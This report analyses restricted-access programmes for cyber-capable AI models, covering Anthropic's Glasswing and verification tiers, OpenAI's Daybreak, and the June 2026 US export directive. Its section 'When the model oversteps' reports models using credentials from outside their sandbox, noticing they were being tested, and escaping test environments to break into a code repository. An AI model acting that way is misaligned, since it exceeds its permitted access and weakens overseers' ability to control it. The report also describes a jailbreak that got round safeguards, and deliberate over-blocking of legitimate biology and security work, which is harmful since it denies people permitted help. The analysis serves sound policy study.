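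The severity of the flaws is also disputed. Garrity compared ratings for the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. In May, the outside firms had confirmed a high or critical rating for 62% of the findings that Mythos Preview had rated that way. Both comparisons suggest that the model exaggerates severity, so Anthropic's early totals based on Claude's own ratings were probably too high.

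Most of the flaws seem to be real. By November the outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed, according to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. But that rate includes flaws that someone else had already reported, and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix because, for example, an attacker could not normally reach the code. A maintainer may therefore see little value in a report that Anthropic counts as a success. An early set of five findings in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, contained one confirmed vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms.

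The small number of fixes is partly due to a shortage of people. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic's first grants did not match this need well. It offered 25 times as much in credits for using the model as it gave in cash to open-source groups, and credits can pay for a model to draft patches but not for a volunteer's time to check them. In August it added a $35 million fund for open-source security, again in credits.

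In October Anthropic also began a free scanning service that sends open-source projects that opt in reports no human has reviewed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) objects that this moves the work of checking onto maintainers, and says curl rejected 19 of the 34 published reports it received.

Some have judged the whole programme harshly based on VulnCheck's count. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported Garrity's finding that Glasswing had led to only 217 fixes in seven months. The full number must be higher, because Mozilla alone fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. The ledger covers Anthropic's open-source scans but not the partners' work on their own code, where most of the fixes probably took place. The public has only the partners' and Anthropic's own accounts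 of that work.

### A gate that depends on many partners

Outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. This kind of restricted access is only as secure as the least careful partner, because an intruder can try to use the accounts of any partner's employees, contractors or suppliers.

The risk of a breach rises quickly with the number of partners, even if each one is careful. If, for illustration, each partner independently had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one breach that year would be about 39% with 50 partners and about 87% with 200.

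Hosting limits the damage from a stolen login, because the intruder does not get a copy of the model and loses access once someone closes the account. But a few days of use could be enough to find a serious flaw and build an exploit.

Anthropic could make the programme fairer by admitting smaller organisations, but many of them have weaker security than Apple or Microsoft. Strict security requirements reduce the risk of a leak, but they also exclude some of the defenders who most need help.

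### Smaller defenders and the danger of wider release

Critics of Glasswing argue that a private company should not decide who gets a capability that matters to national security, and that its choice of first users left smaller defenders exposed. On the second point, HaystackID (2026), a company newsletter, says that defenders outside the programme "inherit the threat model without the tool".

Anthropic's own forecasts support that complaint. In June it expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 members, at most one for every thousand expected to need the tools. Anthropic also expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies might release them without safeguards. Those outside Glasswing would then have little time to prepare.

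The main reply is that a general release in April would have given attackers the model too. Anthropic said in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. The open-source backlog strengthens this reply, since by late May maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. An attacker with unrestricted access to the model could have looked for the other 455, and for the many more that Anthropic had not yet reported. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and users remained exposed until they installed the update.

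The backlog also reduces the value of the head start, because keeping the model from attackers for a few months helps only if defenders repair their software in that time. Companies with paid security teams could do so, but many volunteer projects could not.

The reply also depends on attackers having no good substitute. Anthropic conceded that many generally available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones, and that they were less effective than Mythos Preview at exploiting them. In one independent test, all eight open-weight models tried found a flaw that Anthropic had publicised as a Mythos discovery. That is only one flaw, and finding a flaw is easier than building a working attack. Still, withholding Mythos Preview probably did more to prevent advanced attacks than simple ones.

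Smaller defenders still got some help. A clinic that uses Firefox gets Mozilla's repairs without any access to Mythos, but it gets no such help with custom software or a badly configured network. Some businesses could also use Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests patches. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is more than three times as many patches as Anthropic had counted from its open-source scans by November. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to these customers fixing their own code.

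Access to Mythos itself widened in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who could now use a Mythos model for security work | In what form |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 Glasswing partners | Direct access |
| 2 June | About 150 more partners, once they met the security requirements | Direct access |
| 21 August | Customers with a Claude Enterprise plan | Scan results and suggested patches |
| 6 October | Security teams and some individual researchers, after verification | Direct access, with limits that depend on the tier |

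The August step matters most for judging the reply. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explained that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can instruct a model directly, and that the risk is much lower when they can receive only a particular result, such as a patch. Claude Security therefore runs Mythos 5 in the background on the customer's own code. The customer gets a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic was also working with security companies to build the model into their products in the same way.

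This arrangement gives defenders much of the benefit without giving attackers the model. It still carries some risk, because a list of flaws in widely used code would help an attacker who obtained it. But it shows that Anthropic had more options than limiting the model to a small group or releasing it to everyone. Claude Security was already available in early May, but customers could not run a Mythos model in it until late August. The suspension of Mythos 5 in June explains only a few weeks of that delay. Anthropic may have needed the rest of the time to build protections or find computing capacity, but smaller defenders waited four and a half months for access that carried much less risk than the partners' access did.

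The danger of wider release is therefore a good reason to restrict direct access, but a weaker one for making smaller defenders wait so long for indirect access. It also does not settle who should choose the first users. Someone had to choose them in April, and the White House did not set up its own framework for the most advanced models until June. Anthropic knew the model best and could act at once. Its choices were also broadly sensible, since repairs to widely shared software protect people who never hear of the programme.

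Anthropic could still have made those choices easier to check. Naming every partner might have made them targets for attackers, but publishing the security requirements, the number of refusals and a way to appeal would have carried far less risk. At launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be best placed to run such work. Six months later, Anthropic was still running the programme, and the US government had joined it in vetting the organisations that faced the fewest restrictions.

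## Verification programmes that loosen safeguards in steps

When Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into a verification programme in October 2026, it replaced its own list of partners with an application form. Before that, organisations had to lobby for access to Mythos Preview, and Axios reported in June that they had spent two months doing so. OpenAI was already vetting security researchers and companies. Both developers now ask applicants to prove who they are and what they need a model for, and loosen some safeguards for those they approve.

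### One model, two products

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Any customer can use Fable, but Mythos requires approval. Anthropic released version 5 in June, version 5.1 in September and the current version, 5.2, on 9 November.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists both products at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so Fable and Mythos customers differ in the approval they have rather than the price they pay.

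Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 perform alike on most work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

The difference appears in risky fields, where safeguard classifiers look for most biology research and for high-risk security work, such as writing exploits or penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.2, a weaker model answers instead, either Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Claude Opus 5 for biology (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, so it may not help the user either.

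Goel reported in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that version 5.2 also added what Anthropic called its strongest protections yet against distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers.

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a backlash from AI researchers when they learned at the June launch that questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity could be rerouted to an older model. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable would turn away some legitimate security work.

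Anthropic has since narrowed the blocks. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with 60% fewer blocks in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. The company says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks cannot confirm that, because blocks would also fall if the classifiers let more harmful requests through.

### Where the biology classifier draws the line

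Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because helpful and harmful biology often look the same. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from toxic components of snake venom. An attacker can describe dangerous work in the same terms.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the classifier as a smaller AI system that learns from written rules about which content to allow. It blocks clearly harmful requests and "dual-use" ones, which could serve harmful or harmless purposes. As a safety margin, it also blocks requests that are very likely harmless but close to these categories. Starting with a wide margin let Anthropic release the model weeks or months earlier for non-biologists.

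In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from experts, retrained the classifier and shrank the margin. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. People who asked about symptoms or laboratory results could usually get an answer from Fable. But virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable for their work.

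Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models (Sonnet is a cheaper line than Opus) with safeguards that allow more biology work. It is separate from the programme for security work, and approval for one does not loosen the other's safeguards. A drug company that wants to design proteins and also run test attacks on its own network needs both approvals.

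Such a company benefits mostly from the looser safeguards rather than from a better model. In Anthropic's test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A biologist with unrestricted access to Opus 5.5 would therefore lose little on this task by not having Mythos 5.2, while one with only the public version of either model may get no useful answer.

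Anthropic justifies this strictness by its own assessment that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities unavailable elsewhere. If that is right, wrongly blocking a thousand students may be better than helping one weapons programme. But this risk is a weaker reason to make qualified laboratories wait, because their identity and purpose are much easier to check.

### Three tiers for security work

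Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began with a single level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October it gained three tiers and the Mythos models. The table gives Anthropic's current published terms.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, research into the most severe techniques |
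| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations with teams that do offensive testing | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |
| Login and security rules | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced at least weekly | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, network controls, background checks | The Red Team rules, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |

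Some uses stay forbidden at every level, including extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Help Net Security reported in October that Red Team users still face automatic blocks if they try to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems.

The login rules are meant to stop outsiders from getting in through an approved customer's account, a danger Glasswing had already shown. Multi-factor login requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. A fake website can trick a user into handing over that code, but phishing-resistant methods prevent this. An API key is a password that a program uses, and a key that expires within a week is of little use to someone who steals it later. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login and exclude long-lived keys.

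In Anthropic's console for API customers, every administrator counts towards the user limit for the two higher tiers, even one who never uses the model. If a customer exceeds the limit, all its teams lose their access under the programme until the customer removes someone.

Every tier requires data retention so that Anthropic can look for misuse, but organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep zero data retention for work on their own systems. Anthropic is also developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a service that would automatically monitor data that stays in the customer's own cloud storage.

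Approval covers an organisation's own code and systems, but not work for clients. A security firm needs further approval for each service it sells, and its customers may receive finished results but not prompt the model. In early October, Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for products that use the model in the background. It now accepts these applications at the Defense level if customers cannot direct the model or see its raw answers.

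### The US government's part in the top tier

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government". Applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems and list what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Operating critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, does not by itself qualify an applicant, because Anthropic considers Defense Access sufficient for most such operators.

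Anthropic does not explain whether officials only advise on an application or can veto it. The difference matters most to organisations outside the United States, which may have to satisfy a foreign government before they can test their own infrastructure with the fewest restrictions.

Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for the models they already used. They had met Anthropic's security requirements when they joined, but Anthropic chose them mainly for the reach of their software, whereas new applicants have to prove they need to attack critical systems. A software company that has never tested a power grid can therefore be in this tier even though it would probably not qualify as a new applicant.

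### What Anthropic's test of the tiers shows

Anthropic tested the tiers with CyScenarioBench, a set of tasks in which a model must plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. Claude Opus 5.5 made 50 attempts under each level of access, five for each of ten tasks.

| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point | 4 |
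| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The difference in results between Defense and Red Team Access is far too large to be due to chance. Red Team users also seem to have nearly the model's full capability on these tasks. Their success rate was 68%, and Anthropic elsewhere reports a score of 67.6% for Opus 5.5 on the same benchmark without safeguards. No safeguard interrupted the model under Red Team Access, so the 16 failures there came from the model's own limits.

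In these figures, the safeguards also matter much more than the choice of model. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, less than nine points above the unrestricted Opus 5.5. Moving from Defense to Red Team Access raised the same model's success rate by 60 points.

Fifty attempts are too few for precise estimates. If the attempts were independent, 34 successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 54% to 79%. Repeated attempts at the same task tend to have similar results, so the test may be closer to ten observations than fifty. With ten, the range would be about 38% to 88%. Red Team users met no blocks in 50 attempts, but even if those attempts were independent, the true block rate could be as high as 6%.

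The four successes under Defense Access are harder to interpret because they could all come from one task that the classifier failed to recognise as an attack, or from four different tasks. A single task would be one gap that Anthropic could close, while four would suggest a more general weakness. Blocked attempts may also have produced something useful, since the safeguards did not always stop them at the first prompt.

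The benchmark measures attacks, which Defense Access does not permit, so the 46 blocks are not evidence that the programme fails defenders. To find out how often the tier blocks permitted work, Anthropic would have to test it on malware analysis and similar tasks. It would need another test for users who hide their purpose. An openly hostile first prompt is easy to block, but a real attacker could split the operation into harmless-looking requests.

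Anthropic also set the safeguards, ran the test and published the result itself. The test involved only 150 attempts, so an outside laboratory with the same access could check it with modest resources. Anthropic's results also cannot be compared with those of other developers. Anthropic lists a score of 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on CyScenarioBench, but notes that each developer's scores come from different tasks.

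### OpenAI's separate security models

OpenAI runs its vetting under the names Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. It has released a series of security models, from GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026 to GPT-6 Cyber in November, rather than one model with adjustable safeguards.

The earlier models for verified users were close to the public ones. The GPT-5.5 version for vetted defenders had fewer restrictions on hunting for bugs, studying malware and reverse engineering attacks, according to Axios. *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (Axios, 2026) reported that, after an update in June, this version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. Defenders without approval had a slightly weaker model and more refusals. OpenAI also started a partner programme in June so that vetted security companies could use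 its models to protect their customers.

Most customers got GPT-6 Astra's general abilities within days of its September launch, but OpenAI limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers.

OpenAI widened the gap with GPT-6 Cyber, which it trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities. It reported that the model beats Astra at most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse them. Applicants refused by OpenAI cannot use this better security model, whereas those refused by Anthropic can still use the same underlying model as approved applicants for permitted work.

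Daybreak has two main levels, Daybreak Blue for defenders and Daybreak Red for authorised attack testing. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reported that only some Red customers could use GPT-6 Cyber at first. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributed the limit to the fear that the model could strengthen cyberattacks. On the same day, OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to everyone at the Red level and promised them GPT-6 Cyber over the following weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. A customer's access thus depends on its level and on how long a model has been out.

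Approved customers also pay more, so price can still limit access. TrustList's directory entry *GPT-6-Cyber* lists a price of $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, twice the launch price of Astra and two and a half times that of Mythos 5.2. The higher price could reflect higher running costs or the model's value to security firms.

OpenAI's results support some restriction. Its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to create working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The Vanguard USA reported that the owners of the affected software had patched everything the model found, but UA.News reported that fixes for Firefox were only beginning. The more flaws remained unpatched, the more an attacker could have gained from early access to the model.

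### When the model oversteps

Vetting a customer does not control what the model does once it starts work. A tester may have permission to attack one server, but the model may find an easier route through another company's system. As safeguards loosen, the customer depends more on the model staying within the agreed limits.

Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a program. Most of the tasks could not be solved inside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside it in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement in five months, but it still means more than 50 cases. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

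OpenAI had a more direct reason to work on the problem because its 5.6 models had escaped test environments during the summer and broken into part of a large online code repository. The company trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of that incident and now monitors the model more closely during high-risk work.

### A lone maintainer applies

Suppose one volunteer maintains a widely used open-source library for compressing files. A stranger reports a flaw, and the maintainer wants to know whether an attacker could exploit it. Public Claude models can review the code and help write a patch. But if the maintainer asks Fable to show that the flaw is exploitable, the classifier may send the request to Opus 4.8.

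The maintainer can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access as an individual with any paid plan. The application requires a passport or similar photo ID and a description of the security work, and may also require a live selfie. Links to public evidence speed up the review, but a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. The maintainer cannot correct the application after sending it, but should have an answer in about two days.

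Once approved, the maintainer can use Mythos 5.2 to confirm the flaw and judge its severity. Mythos use costs extra on the cheapest subscription. Having the model read a million tokens of code through the API costs $8, which most volunteers could afford occasionally. The same approval covers independent bug hunting, but if a company hires the maintainer to secure its product, that counts as client work and needs separate permission.

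Anthropic does not admit individuals to Red Team Access, so the maintainer can validate a flaw but still cannot develop a full exploit. The two can be hard to separate, because exploiting a flaw is often the most convincing way to prove that it is dangerous. The maintainer must also let Anthropic keep the conversations, which may describe an unpatched vulnerability.

OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest security model, to organisations that have Daybreak Red access, a further approval for the model itself, and single sign-on through their own login system. A volunteer working alone is unlikely to have such a system. Daybreak Blue is the more natural level for a defender, but some security researchers complain that its limits leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

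The maintainer can therefore get more access from Anthropic, which offers individuals its strongest model with some safeguards still in place. A large company with a Claude Enterprise plan can get part of the same benefit without joining the programme, through Claude Security, which now scans code with Mythos 5.2. The maintainer's ordinary subscription does not include Claude Security.

### Who the paperwork excludes

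The Red Team tier requires the most documents. An established testing firm needs only one piece of evidence in its own name, such as an industry accreditation, membership of a recognised association or a recent credit for discovering a catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without any of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with professional certificates, and provide public information about its services and evidence of recent work.

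Newcomers can still qualify for consideration under these rules. A two-person firm founded last month can do so if it finds a flaw and gets credit in the firm's name. A lone consultant with an unusual speciality and no published findings has a harder time, even if every client would vouch for the work.

The security rules may exclude more organisations than the proof-of-competence requirements do. Company devices and background checks are normal at a bank but difficult for an open-source foundation whose contributors work on their own laptops in several countries. A hospital with no testers of its own cannot use the tier directly, because Anthropic wants its outside testing firm to apply.

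The system suits companies like Escape, which works only in offensive security and builds automated attack-testing tools. Escape joined Anthropic's programme to use the models in its research. Such a company can spread the cost of compliance over many customers, and approval helps it compete with firms that are still waiting.

Paperwork also won't stop every attacker. A criminal working alone would struggle to produce a registered company, certified staff and evidence of past work, but a hostile state could create a front company with all three. The checks are most useful against less organised attackers, so Anthropic has to rely on monitoring to catch the others. This need for monitoring is a fair argument for compulsory data retention. But the limits of paperwork also suggest that Anthropic could accept other evidence from small applicants, such as references from known maintainers, without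 losing much protection.

### Reasons and appeals

In October, Anthropic published general reasons why it might refuse an organisation, including the nature of the organisation's work, difficulty in confirming its identity, and the tier it applied for. Anthropic also considers whether a government could force the organisation to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

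These reasons describe what Anthropic looks at in general, but the company doesn't promise to explain individual refusals. It promises only to email a decision or a request for more information. A refused applicant can keep using the public models and any lower tier it qualified for, and can apply again after seven days.

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, which describes an earlier version of the programme, said that the company expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and provided a form for appeals. The later versions describe reapplication but do not mention appeals, even though the programme now controls access to stronger models.

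Reapplication is quick, and it may work better than an appeal for someone who chose the wrong account type or sent a broken link. It is little help to an applicant rejected because of their country or customers, since those will not have changed a week later. In that case, an appeal could bring in a second reviewer and require Anthropic to justify its judgement. Applicants for Specialized Access also cannot tell, without an explanation, whether Anthropic or the US government objected.

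## The export-control directive of June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to all customers and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Within hours, Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer.

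The licence requirement applied "until further notice". PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported that the letter included a threat of prosecution. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* described the directive as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. The directive came ten days after President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary vetting of new models.

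### What counts as an export

Under export controls, a government identifies technologies that could help a foreign army or spy agency and requires anyone who wants to send them abroad to get a licence first. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system for civilian technology with possible military uses. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations, cover software and technical information as well as physical goods.

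Sharing controlled technology within the United States can count as an export. If an engineer in California gives controlled source code to an Indian colleague there, the rules treat this as an export to India, called a "deemed export", because the colleague could take that knowledge home. The rule does not apply to colleagues who are US citizens or permanent residents.

The Commerce Department can impose a new licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

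Lutnick's letter cited two authorities, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on military-intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter required a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

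Commerce could defend the worldwide scope by pointing out that a Chinese agency might open an account in Canada. But the same agency could work through an American front company, which the letter did nothing to prevent.

### Does a hosted model fit the rules?

Commerce could have treated the model's weights, its answers, or any use of the model as the export. Rozenshtein considers the weights the best fit because they are the technology itself. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would apply to Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix any problem with the safeguards, but not to ordinary users.

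Some of the models' answers might also count as controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items. An answer containing a working exploit could therefore qualify, while a recipe or a contract summary could not. The letter named the two models but did not mention particular kinds of answers.

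That leaves use of the model. For a foreign national inside the United States, the legal question is whether letting someone send prompts "releases" the technology to them. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts it, for three reasons:

- Commerce explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to a technology is not a release.
- It has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and a Fable user likewise never sees the weights or source code.
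- The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

Commerce could answer that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code, which is also possible but laborious. The comparison probably understates the danger, since Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories distill its models. But the argument would apply to every strong hosted model, and Commerce had restricted only two.

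The House of Representatives had also acted as if existing law did not cover remote use. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology over the internet. The Biden administration had put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. Rozenshtein called the authority for the June directive at least plausible on its face, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay called it "novel and uncertain". The reasoning works for an employee who handles the weights but is hard to extend to someone who types a question into an app.

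### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Anthropic could have complied selectively only if it had known who was behind each request. The table shows how the letter's wording applies to five users, assuming that using the model counts as an export.

| User | Licence needed? | What Anthropic would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio | No | Citizenship and location |
| Permanent resident in California | No | Immigration status and location |
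| Engineer in California on a temporary work visa | Yes | Immigration status |
| US citizen in Paris | Probably, because the letter covered every destination abroad | Location |
| Shopper using an American store's chatbot built on Fable 5 | Depends on the shopper | The identity of someone with no Anthropic account |

A billing address or an internet address indicates a customer's rough location but not their citizenship. Even a passport check would not be enough for business customers, because many people and programs can share one account. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* pointed out that companies might have to control internal tools, automated agents and any other system that passes prompts to the model. If a foreign contractor's request reached Fable through one of these systems, the company might have exported the model unintentionally.

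Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the order took effect immediately and that Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The company could not have built one over a weekend for a product that it said had reached hundreds of millions of people. The policy writer Dean W. Ball, quoted in *American Government Takes Down Claude*, expected Americans to have to prove their citizenship to use the models if the controls lasted.

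Selective compliance would have been easier for Mythos 5, because Anthropic already knew the few organisations that used it. Those organisations would still have had to keep their foreign employees from using the model.

The government may not have minded the full shutdown much. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. If he is right, the nationality-based directive led to one of the outcomes officials had originally sought, the model's withdrawal for all users.

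### The evidence for the directive

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said publicly that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown officials a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks claimed that it could make a cyberweapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

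The partner was Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed a researcher's findings to officials.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, that it had received only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood the technique, a user asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over such a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard were applied to every developer.

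Anthropic's later account disclosed that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, which the first statement did not mention. But it reported that all eight other models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, foreigners barred from using Fable 5 could have got the same help elsewhere in this case.

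Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result, but there is some outside support. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a security researcher who saw the underlying work and considered it defensive research rather than a jailbreak. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, found the company's safeguards "extraordinarily strong" before and after the changes it made in June.

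The government's better argument is that a regulator should stop a possible export first and judge the technical merits later, a view Loveless sets out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. On 12 June officials knew that someone had got past the safeguards of a three-day-old model that, without them, was better at hacking than any other model. They could not yet know how much further the method would go. This is a fair reason for a pause of a few days, but it gets weaker once the developer and the government have examined the report together.

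A jailbreak of Fable also does not explain the restriction on Mythos 5, whose users were already allowed to do security work with fewer safeguards. Concern about China might explain it. Hoefer cites a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and could copy it. That report relies on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

### Who got access back first

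| Date in 2026 | Change | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Both models off for all customers | Commerce barred foreign nationals; Anthropic switched off everyone |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 allowed for listed organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees | Commerce |
| 30 June | Controls on both models lifted | Commerce |
| 1 July | Fable 5 back worldwide on Anthropic's own services | Anthropic |

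Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, removed the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex and for their foreign employees. All other organisations remained under the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce had assessed "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the model would reach someone unauthorised, and found the safeguards adequate.

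Accounts of the list differ. Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) describes a small group of American cybersecurity firms, while Reddie describes major companies and government agencies. Neither explains why some firms were included and others were not.

The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense as a precaution because it went to a short list of known organisations. By then the rule had moved far from nationality. A French engineer at a company on the list could use Mythos 5 that weekend, while an American subscriber still could not use Fable 5. Anthropic could apply a list of employers easily, which it could never do with a rule about citizenship.

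To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing capacity for joint research. Lutnick then announced that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported.

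Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds had to wait for Anthropic to restore the model there. Although the legal controls had ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on 30 June over Mythos access for the rest of its Glasswing partners, both American and foreign.

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed scale for rating jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting one with four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone can find it. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on the first two. It might score high on the others, because asking a model to find and fix bugs is easy and obvious. A shared scale would help both sides describe their disagreement, but someone would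 still have to decide which criteria matter most.

### Objections to the process

At least 100 AI executives, cybersecurity experts and academics wrote to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to express concern about the administration's actions, according to The National. The concern therefore extended well beyond Anthropic, but the letter is weak evidence of whether the jailbreak was dangerous, since few of the signatories could probably have checked.

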